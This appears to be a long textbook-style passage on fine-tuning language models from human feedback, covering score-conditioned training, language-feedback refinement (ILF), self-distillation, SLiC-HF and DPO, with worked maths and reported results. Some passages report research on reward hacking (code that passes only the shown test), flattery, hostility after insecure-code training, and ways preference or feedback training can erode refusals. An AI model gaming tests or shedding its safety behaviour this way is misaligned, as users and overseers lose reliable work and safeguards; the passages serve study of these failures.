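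One check is to ask the model for bad outputs and see whether quality drops. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. An off-the-shelf chat model solved 76 to 78% of a set of maths problems whether the prompt asked for an answer that would earn praise or harsh criticism. A model trained with feedback as its label solved 68.5% when the prompt asked for praise and 17.1% when it asked for criticism.

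Even a model that follows its labels reproduces the raters' mistakes. In the earlier example, where 20% of outputs were good and raters were wrong 20% of the time, only half of the approved outputs were good, so a model asked for "Good" would write bad ones half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that changing the requested score cannot always fix the problem. Labelling each output with the share of a large panel that approved it would fix it, because a model asked for about 80% approval would then write only good outputs.

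Developers may also be tempted to request scores that are rare or absent in the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee that weakens as the requested score becomes rarer and disappears if no example has it. The NVIDIA team requested a score of 5.0, although most of its data lay between −2.5 and 2.5, and reported that this worked better. But a request for −5.0 turned a question about time management into a garbled instruction to write Python code. A model can sometimes extrapolate from the scores in its training data, but developers can only find out where this fails by testing. It is safer to start with a high score that many training examples share.

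### Written feedback as the label

A single score may not show why an output failed. In the toy example, a reader might describe summary C as "accurate, but it leaves out her question" and say that another "includes the question but gets the week wrong". Both might get the label "Bad". If the comments serve as labels instead, a developer can later ask for a summary that is "accurate and includes her question", even if no training example had that comment.

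With this hope, Luo and colleagues train the model to produce each answer given the question and the feedback the answer received. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces the approach to a 2024 method called ALT, which, unlike earlier work, kept written feedback in the training prompt.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-5-nano to imitate human reviewers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was:

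| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Filtering for correct answers | 30.4% |
| Written feedback, one fixed dataset | 28.8% |
| Written feedback, then repeated rounds | 38.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 38.4% |

On a fixed dataset, the method did worse than filtering. It matched reinforcement learning only after further rounds in which the model wrote new answers conditioned on positive feedback and received fresh comments on them. Quark showed the same pattern.

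The wording of the feedback affected the results. In a separate comparison, comments in the casual style of ordinary users gave 32.8%, while comments in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%. Requests for concise answers made the repeated rounds unstable, because short answers were praised for being short and the next round made them even shorter, so the researchers removed all feedback about length.

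The experiments used simulated feedback on problems with right answers, so they don't show how well the method handles real readers' comments on prose. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a different method to train a model that needs no feedback when used. The model writes a draft and then a second version with feedback in the prompt, and reinforcement learning on both versions carries the improvement over to prompts without feedback.

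### Naming a fault in the training prompt

Sometimes every example in a dataset has the same fault, so there are no clean ones to label "Good". In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the fault to every training prompt, then leave it out when the model is used. They trained a model on programming solutions that were all cheats, passing only the test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts included instructions to cheat, the trained model cheated less in use than one trained without them. With two of the four instructions, it also wrote more correct solutions than before training.

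Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the fault less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, that answer adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.99, the same answer adds only about 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

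The method could suit biased human judgments if the developer knows about the bias in advance. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' raters favoured copied sentences, so a developer could ask for copying in every training prompt. Neither paper tests this use.

The wording of the instruction can make a large difference. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in maths answers much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that brought out the fault before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to bring out harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refuses. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

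The fault can also return. In early experiments by Wichers and colleagues, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when prompted to. Training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations. When Tan and colleagues used the method on models trained this way, it removed most of the hostility, but the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training, could still bring it back.

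## Turning written criticism into better training examples

Filtering and conditional training can only use texts that the model has already written. With written criticism, a model can refine its drafts into better training examples, without anyone having to write them by hand.

Suppose the toy model drafts summary C, which leaves out the woman's question. A thumbs down carries at most one bit of information and a score from 1 to 7 at most 2.8 bits, while a comment such as "add that she wants to know how to make amends" specifies what to change. If the model has a 5% chance of writing the complete summary D on each attempt without the comment, five attempts would include D 23% of the time. If the comment raises that chance to 60%, five attempts would include D 99% of the time.

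### Imitation learning from language feedback

The main example is imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested on summaries. It has five steps:

1. The model drafts a summary of a post.
2. A person describes the draft's most important fault.
3. A language model reads the post, the draft and the comment, and writes five refinements.
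4. A language model picks the refinement that best meets the criticism.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model to write the chosen refinement from the post alone.

The training prompt in the last step leaves out the comment, so the model needs no feedback label when people use it. To pick a refinement, the researchers ask a model whether the new text incorporates the feedback. Each refinement's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over five wordings of the question.

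The method starts from an ideal distribution in which better texts are more likely:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{\lambda R(x,y)}$$

Here *R* is the quality of a text and λ controls how strongly quality counts. Bringing the model close to this distribution amounts to SFT on samples from it, but nobody can draw such samples. The refinements come from a different distribution, *q*, which results from drafting, commenting and rewriting. In principle, a weight on each refinement corrects for the difference:

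$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Computing *q* would mean adding up every possible draft and every comment a person might make on it. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is the same for all the sampled refinements, on the grounds that good criticism makes all of them good. It then cancels out, and the weight of refinement *i* depends only on the scores:

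$$w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda R_j}}$$

If the five refinements score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the best one gets 25% of the weight when λ is 1 and over 99% when λ is 50. The researchers let λ grow without limit, so the best refinement gets all the weight and the loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss on that refinement.

The assumption is unrealistic because the refining model may write one refinement far more often than another that is equally good. The full weight would count stock phrasings less. Without it, the trained model learns the refining model's habits along with its corrections.

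The shortcut may still be worth taking. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested similar weights in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* and got more stable training and better results without them. Such a weight is a product over all the tokens in a text, so small differences build up. If each of 200 tokens is 2% less likely without the comment than with it, the weight is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. A few texts with unusually large weights can then dominate the training.

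### 5,000 comments on Reddit summaries

Scheurer and colleagues hired workers to comment on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, the same worker also compared two other drafts and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. The data and the human evaluations together cost $40,000. An early FeedME model wrote the drafts, refined them, and selected the best refinements. OpenAI didn't allow outsiders to fine-tune that model, so the researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead.

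Raters then compared each system's summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones:

| System | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| FeedME, without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements | 31.3% |
| The same, with the best of 64 outputs | 50.8% |

Training on refinements gave a win rate 2.4 points higher than training on human summaries and four points higher than training on the unimproved drafts. The 2.4-point lead is about one standard error of the difference and would mean little by itself, but refinements also beat human summaries with 100 and 1,000 examples.

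The comparisons proved at least as useful as the comments. A reward model trained on them chose the best of 64 FeedME summaries, and the chosen summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model, though this requires generating 64 drafts per request. Combining the two methods gave the 50.8%, but that figure comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries.

The researchers also checked how much the comments improved the refinements themselves:

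| Refinement | Preferred to the draft | Fixes the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Without a comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With a comment, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With a comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

About half of the final improvement over the draft comes from asking the model to try again. Even among the chosen refinements, 43% did not fix the draft's main fault, so many training targets still contained it. The human summaries avoided it 74% of the time, which is not very surprising because the worker who wrote the comment also wrote the summary.

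Selecting the best refinement was a weak point. The model's choice beat a randomly chosen refinement 56% of the time, but the longest refinement did so 65% of the time. Raters probably valued the extra detail, but a developer who selects by length could easily end up with padding.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reported a smaller experiment whose result looked much more impressive, but against a weaker baseline. A model trained with only 100 comments reached a win rate of 51% against summaries written by Reddit users. Raters preferred the purpose-written summaries of 2023 to those Reddit summaries 72% of the time. The researchers had also written the comments themselves, often spelling out what a better summary would include. With 100 comments from hired workers, the later model did worse than FeedME. It therefore seems sensible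 to ask critics to say what the text should contain as well as what is wrong with it.

### Criticism of computer programs

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, also applied ILF to code, using a 6.1-billion-parameter model and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Workers commented on programs that had failed. For example, one program added up a whole list when the task was to add every other element, and the comment explained how to step through the list two elements at a time.

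Each annotation cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average, including a corrected program that the worker wrote for comparison. The model could hardly use the comments at first, and only 2% of its rewrites passed the tests. After training on 44 human corrections, a separate copy passed 19% of the time. This copy produced 78 correct programs, one per problem, for training the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Pass rate, one attempt | Pass rate, ten attempts |
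|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's rewrites, based on its own comments | 25% | 59% |
| Human corrections | 33% | 68% |
| Model rewrites, based on human comments | 36% | 68% |

The final score of 36% is ten points above the model's score before fine-tuning. The paper highlights the larger rise from 22%, which is the score after training on MBPP's own solutions. With only 100 test problems, the three-point lead over human corrections could easily be chance. The lead over InstructGPT's comments is larger, but InstructGPT was a 2022 model, and the researchers expected the gap to narrow.

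Code also makes ILF easier, since the tests reject every failed rewrite. Nothing comparable removes a summary that still has the fault.

### Why better targets can teach less

In both experiments, training on human-written targets worked no better than training on the refinements, even though the human-written targets were at least as good. A likely reason is that the refinements are closer to what the model would already write. Before training, GPT-3 had a lower loss on the refinements than on the human summaries. Similarly, the code model assigned very low probability to more of MBPP's solutions than of the refinements. With such targets, the model has to learn an unfamiliar style as well as the correction.

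But training can change a model substantially even when the loss is low. Fine-tuning on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than fine-tuning on human summaries did. This surprised Scheurer and colleagues, who suggest that the larger change may partly explain the larger gain.

The toy example shows how both can be true. The toy model has an average loss of 1.142 on its own unfiltered drafts, and training on them would not change the model. If every target were the vague summary A, the loss would start lower, at ln 2, or 0.69. But a model that learned to write only A would have a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original. Uniform targets are easy to predict, but they narrow what the model writes. One model's refinements may well be more uniform than summaries by many different people.

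### Which models can refine

ILF depends on a model that can act on a comment. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 models to remove up to three named words from a sentence with up to ten offensive words. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, returned exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The next largest, with 6.7 billion, scored 8.2%, and the smaller ones less than 2%. The model must follow the instruction and copy everything else correctly, so small errors add up.

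Model size is now less of a limit on learning to refine than it was. The code model had only 6.1 billion parameters and learned to refine code from 44 examples, although its success rate fell when a comment covered several bugs. A small trial with the intended model is therefore a better way to judge whether it can refine than its parameter count.

### People's edits as targets

An editor can also fix the draft directly, which takes more work but avoids the refining model's mistakes. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers made over 8,000 edits to text from three language models. Other writers ranked the human-edited versions first, the model-edited versions second and the unedited text last. For literary style, an expert's edit may still be a better training target than a model's.

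Users of writing assistants edit drafts for their own purposes, so developers get the edits without paying for them. Whether SFT on these edits works depends on how thorough they are. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse users who turn any draft into the ideal text with a probability of at least γ. Under their assumptions, editing shrinks the distance between the drafts' distribution and the ideal one to at most (1 − γ) times what it was. A model that fits the edits perfectly would therefore close at least 80% of the gap if γ is 0.8, but is only guaranteed to close 10% if γ is 0.1.

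They tested this with a language model playing the user. Some simulated users fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only part of it. They then measured how much editing the trained model's output still needed, relative to its length. For summaries, SFT on thorough edits reduced this from 0.95 to 0.54, but SFT on partial edits only reduced it from 0.94 to 0.93. The pattern for emails was similar but weaker. An edited output can therefore be a poor training example, because users don't necessarily approve of the text they leave unchanged.

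Readers can also mark faults without fixing them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair of long answers, only 9% more than choosing the better answer. The 8-billion-parameter model that had written the answers then rewrote the disliked passages.

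SFT on the 277 finished rewrites did not help. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating was 1383 before training and 1377 after. A rewrite shares much of its text with the original, and SFT gives the unchanged words as much weight as the corrected ones. When the researchers then trained the model on pairs of originals and rewrites, its rating rose to 1612, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to beating the pre-SFT model about 79% of the time.

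### Models that criticise and edit

A model can also learn to write criticism from human examples. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one 70-billion-parameter model to comment on answers and another to edit them. Their data included human comments on 81,642 answers and human edits of 14,461. They left out answers that most annotators found perfect or useless, because perfect answers need no editing and useless ones need a complete rewrite.

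After SFT alone, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model can get a low loss by copying. A round of reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored good edits higher than bad or missing ones, fixed the problem.

The comments seemed to help on hard prompts but not on easier ones. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the SFT editor raised the score from 85.0 to 86.4 with comments, but lowered it to 84.5 without them. That difference is only suggestive, because the margins of error are about 1.5 points. On the easier AlpacaEval, the editor scored 64.4 with comments and 67.4 without.

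The researchers then generated many drafts, comments and edits for each prompt, selected the best results and used them for SFT. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 88.8. Much of this gain could come from imitating a stronger model, since the model that wrote the drafts already scored 85.0. Training that model on the edited answers raised its score to 88.4, and this smaller gain is a fairer estimate of what the editing added.

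A language model assigned these scores. In a small test of the full system, before any of this SFT, people judged the edited answers better for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. If editing made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

### Learning from feedback without a rewrite

Work from 2026 skips the finished refinement. The model reads the feedback and then reassesses its original answer one token at a time. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call the model with feedback in its prompt the self-teacher. They train the model without feedback to match the self-teacher's predictions:

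$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *f* is the feedback, and the bar means that training treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed. Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. The self-teacher still gives "YES" a high probability, so training barely changes that token's probability, but it gives the comma a low one. If the comma's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its log ratio is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the comma less likely. Training on a rewrite instead raises the probability of every token in the rewrite.

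On a set of 131 programming problems, self-distillation reached 48.8%, up from 27.9% before training. SFT on the self-teacher's correct answers, which is close to ILF, reached 42.7%, and reinforcement learning reached 41.2%. SFT also lowered the model's creative writing score the most, from 13.7 to 8.9, compared with 11.1 after self-distillation. The advantage of self-distillation depended on model size, and it did worse than reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

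The self-teacher can also change too fast. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely along with the model, training eventually broke down. A slowly changing self-teacher worked slightly better than a frozen one. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher worked best on chemistry questions and that the fastest-changing one left the model worse than before training.

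The content of the feedback also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that comments on the individual steps of an answer led to scores 5.27 points higher than showing the self-teacher a reference solution. A reference solution is worded differently throughout, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right.

*A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists human criticism as one possible source of feedback, but many of the experiments use error messages or comments from models. In a creative writing experiment, Song and colleagues had a large model comment on a smaller one's stories, then trained the smaller model to make its first attempts more like its better second attempts. On one story benchmark, the smaller model's grade rose from 4.20 to 8.80 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for reinforcement learning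 without comments. A language model did the grading, so human readers might see a smaller difference.

The closest test with real people is *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), which used users' next messages in 14,000 logged chats as feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but became slightly worse at maths and coding. Plain SFT on the logged answers cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, partly because older models had written those answers and users were often unhappy with them.

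When the next message was unrelated to the answer, the log ratios stayed near zero, so the model learned almost nothing from it. But self-distillation does not distinguish fair complaints from harmful ones. A user who keeps objecting to refusals could gradually train the model to stop refusing.

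## Training on pairs of better and worse outputs

Self-distillation makes the words that drew a complaint less likely. Preference pairs can do something similar without written feedback, because when someone chooses between two summaries, the model can be trained to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The hard part is deciding how much to lower the probability of the worse one.

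### Pushing bad text down without limit

The most obvious loss adds the ordinary SFT loss on the better text to the same loss on the worse text with its sign reversed:

$$-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \alpha \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Here *y_w* is the better text (the winner), *y_l* is the worse one (the loser), and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training lowers the probability of the worse text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this form of the unlikelihood loss as a baseline.

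Suppose two summaries of 40 tokens each have a log probability of −80, and α is 1. Learning the better summary perfectly lowers the loss by at most 80. Reducing the probability of every token in the worse summary to one in a million lowers the loss by 473, and reducing it to one in a billion lowers the loss by 749. The loss has no minimum, as with a reversed loss on rejected texts alone.

Lowering the probability of bad summaries without limit damages fluency because they share most of their words and grammar with good summaries of the same post, so ordinary language becomes less likely too. The lost probability moves to other text, and nothing in the loss function requires that text to be sensible. In Rafailov and colleagues' samples, the model summarised a Reddit post about dating with the word "girl" followed by almost nothing but repetitions of "when". They left the method out of their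 summary and dialogue comparisons for this reason.

The original unlikelihood loss was gentler. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, 2019) penalised an unwanted token with probability *p* by −log(1 − *p*). This penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.01 as *p* drops from 0.5 to 0.01, so lowering *p* further barely reduces the loss. They applied it to repeated words, alongside the ordinary likelihood loss. The share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 6%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Training against bad text can therefore work if the penalty becomes negligible once that text is unlikely.

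### A margin and an SFT term

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, stop the push at a fixed margin, δ, and add an SFT term:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log p_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

With a margin of 1, the first part of the loss is zero once the better text is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the worse one. The second part keeps the model fluent by training it on a target text, which can be a human-written summary or the best of the model's own drafts. Both worked about equally well.

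Both versions of the method start from the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. In the simpler version, the summariser trains directly on those pairs. In the other, an 11-billion-parameter ranking model first learns to predict the raters' choices. The summariser, which has 770 million parameters, then writes eight drafts per post, and the ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament, with each of the seven matches yielding one training pair.

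For the main test, three raters compared four summaries of each of 100 posts. One came from a model with continued SFT on the best of the eight drafts, which is filtered fine-tuning:

| | Human reference | SFT | Continued SFT on best drafts | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality, 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Judged factual | 94.2% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

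The first row exaggerates the difference because it gives no credit for a close second place. On average quality, continued SFT gained 0.22 points over the SFT model and SLiC-HF gained 0.72. Both methods used the same ranking model, so the extra half point probably comes mostly from training on the losing drafts, which filtering discards. SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer, at about 38 words versus 28, but raters still preferred them among summaries of similar length.

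Training directly on the human pairs was less stable. The summaries kept getting longer, possibly because other models had written the texts in those pairs. The ranking model still scored the best checkpoint's summaries above the references 83% of the time, compared with 52% after SFT on only the summaries that raters had preferred. However, the ranking model was trained on the same judgments, so its scores are not an independent evaluation.

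Zhao and colleagues compared their summaries with those published by Stiennon and colleagues from the larger RLHF model. SLiC-HF won 66% to 34%. With a reward model in place of the ranking model, it won 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were again slightly longer, and at equal length the two systems performed about equally well. That is still a good result for a much smaller summariser, though it relied on a larger model to judge summaries. SLiC-HF's training step also needs a quarter of the memory that PPO usually needs for model weights, because it keeps one model loaded instead of four.

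### From choices to rewards

The margin in SLiC-HF is somewhat arbitrary. DPO instead derives its loss from the RLHF objective, starting with a model of how people choose.

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in which each option has a hidden strength, and the chance of choosing an option is its share of the combined strength. If the strength of a text is *e* raised to its reward *r*, the chance that a person prefers text 1 to text 2 is

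$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. RLHF usually fits its reward model with this formula. If summary D has a reward of 0.9 and A has 0.1, a reader prefers D with probability σ(0.8), or 69%.

### The best model under the KL penalty

RLHF then looks for the model π that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

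$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The solution has the same form as the result of repeated filtering:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the sum of these products over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best model, solve the equation for the reward:

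$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

In the toy example, let the reward be the chance of approval and β be 0.25:

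| Summary | Original probability | Reward | Factor *e*^(*r*/β) | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.746 | 14% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 3.32 | 0.996 | 19% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.6 | 11.02 | 1.653 | 32% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | 36.60 | 1.830 | 35% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 5.225 | 100% |

Readers would approve about 58% of this model's output, up from 27.5%.

Four products are easy to add up, but nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for all possible summaries. RLHF therefore approaches the solution by trial and error.

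### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that *Z*(*x*) cancels out when one compares two texts for the same prompt, because both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*) and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards. In the table, D goes from 5% to 35%, which gives 0.25 × ln(0.350/0.05) = 0.487. A falls from 50% to 14%, which gives −0.313. Neither number equals the summary's reward, but they differ by 0.8, as do the rewards themselves, 0.9 and 0.1.

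The log-probability ratio, multiplied by β, can therefore stand in for the reward. Replacing π* with the model in training and taking the negative log probability of the rater's choice gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

To compute the loss for a pair, one needs four log probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the frozen reference model. Here are three cases with β at 0.1, the paper's default:

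| Change in better text's log probability | Change in worse text's log probability | Difference × β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| −2 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the two models are identical. The second row shows the result a developer would hope for. The third row has a lower loss, even though the better text is about seven times less likely than at the start.

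DPO measures both texts against the reference model, which is an advantage over the SLiC-HF margin. A long text usually has a lower probability than a short one because it has more tokens, so SLiC-HF can incur a large loss when raters prefer the longer summary. In DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, regardless of length.

Each pair's effect on the model also shrinks as the model learns, because the pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong choice. That probability is 50% at the start, 33% in the second row and under 1% once the difference times β reaches 5. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the unlikelihood loss's collapse to its lack of such a weight.

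The loss on a single pair never reaches zero, so training can always lower it a little by widening the gap. If many raters judge the same two texts and 31% prefer A, the gap stops growing at 0.8. With only one vote per pair, each choice looks unanimous. A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss as smallest when the difference between the two log ratios is exactly 1/(2β). If β is 0.1, the target is 5, and a larger difference raises the loss.

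### A supervised method with a reinforcement learning goal

DPO is supervised learning in the sense that it minimises a classification loss on a fixed set of labelled examples. Each example is a prompt with two texts, labelled with the rater's choice, and the model samples nothing during training. In SFT, the label is instead a text for the model to reproduce. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as alignment in a "supervised learning-like fashion".

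Others class DPO by its goal. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) formulates all preference tuning as a reinforcement learning problem and lists DPO among the offline methods, which learn from data collected beforehand. The survey also classes some kinds of filtered fine-tuning as online methods, because the model keeps generating new samples. Both the supervised and the reinforcement learning descriptions of DPO are accurate. The supervised description is more useful to a developer planning the work, since DPO needs no sampling loop, but the reinforcement learning description makes it clearer that training optimizes a reward and that the model can learn to exploit errors in the judgments.

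### The first results on summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on the same Reddit comparisons. They started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human references. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, which means always choosing the most likely next token. Further SFT on only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the model.

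At higher temperatures, where sampling is more random, PPO's results fell as low as the base model's, while DPO's fell less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the references 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

People also compared the summaries directly. They preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time, although two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. They preferred the plain SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so this PPO model was only modestly better than SFT. The experiment shows that DPO could match or beat one implementation of RLHF with much less effort. Lambert recalls that DPO's release set off a fierce debate about how best to learn from preferences. DPO did less well in later comparisons with better-tuned reinforcement learning.

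A broader test supports DPO over the older supervised methods. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on the same mix of public preference data. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO did at least as well as SLiC and conditional training at every size, but the differences were significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. For models with up to 7 billion, none of the methods improved much on SFT alone.

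### When the better text becomes less likely

In practice, training often lowers the probability of both texts, as in the third row of the loss table. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Other texts must then gain probability, which is harmless if they are paraphrases of the better text. But when the researchers trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%.

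A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that one feature affecting each word's score is how affirmative it is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. To favour "No" over "Never", training can make the model lean towards affirmative words, because "No" is the less negative of the two. If the lean grows by 0.5, the three scores change by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.75:

| Word | Probability before | Probability after |
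|---|---|---|
| No | 90% | 84% |
| Never | 5% | 4% |
| Yes | 5% | 13% |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times, so the DPO loss has improved. Real models represent words with thousands of features, but the mathematics is similar. The features two similar texts share cancel out, and training pushes the model along whatever difference remains.

Training on pairs of outputs can partly undo a model's safety training. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training often favoured one refusal over another. After training, the share of these prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

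*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that better and worse answers both lose probability on test prompts as well as in the training pairs. This alone does not mean the model has become worse. In *AIPO* (2024), performance improved under a variant of DPO while the log probabilities of both texts fell, and Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following. The danger seems greatest when the two texts are alike and a text with the opposite meaning would be harmful.

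### Keeping the better text likely

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the better text, multiplied by a weight α, as SLiC-HF does with its target text. In the loss table, the better text's log probability is 4 higher in the second row than in the third, while the DPO losses differ by only 0.032. Any α above 0.008 therefore gives the second row the lower combined loss. If the SFT loss is an average over 40 tokens instead of a sum, α must be above 0.32. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a ready-made setting for this in TRL, a popular training library, with both losses weighted 1.

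*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) tested DPO with an added SFT term on maths problems, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. Under plain DPO, the correct solutions became less likely during training, especially if the model had first gone through SFT on them. With the SFT term, correct solutions became more likely and incorrect ones less likely, and accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over several rounds. SFT alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones.

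Another option is to remove pairs whose two texts are too similar. Razin and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts. Training on more similar pairs caused larger drops in the better text's probability, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict these drops, so a draft and its light revision are not necessarily a bad pair.

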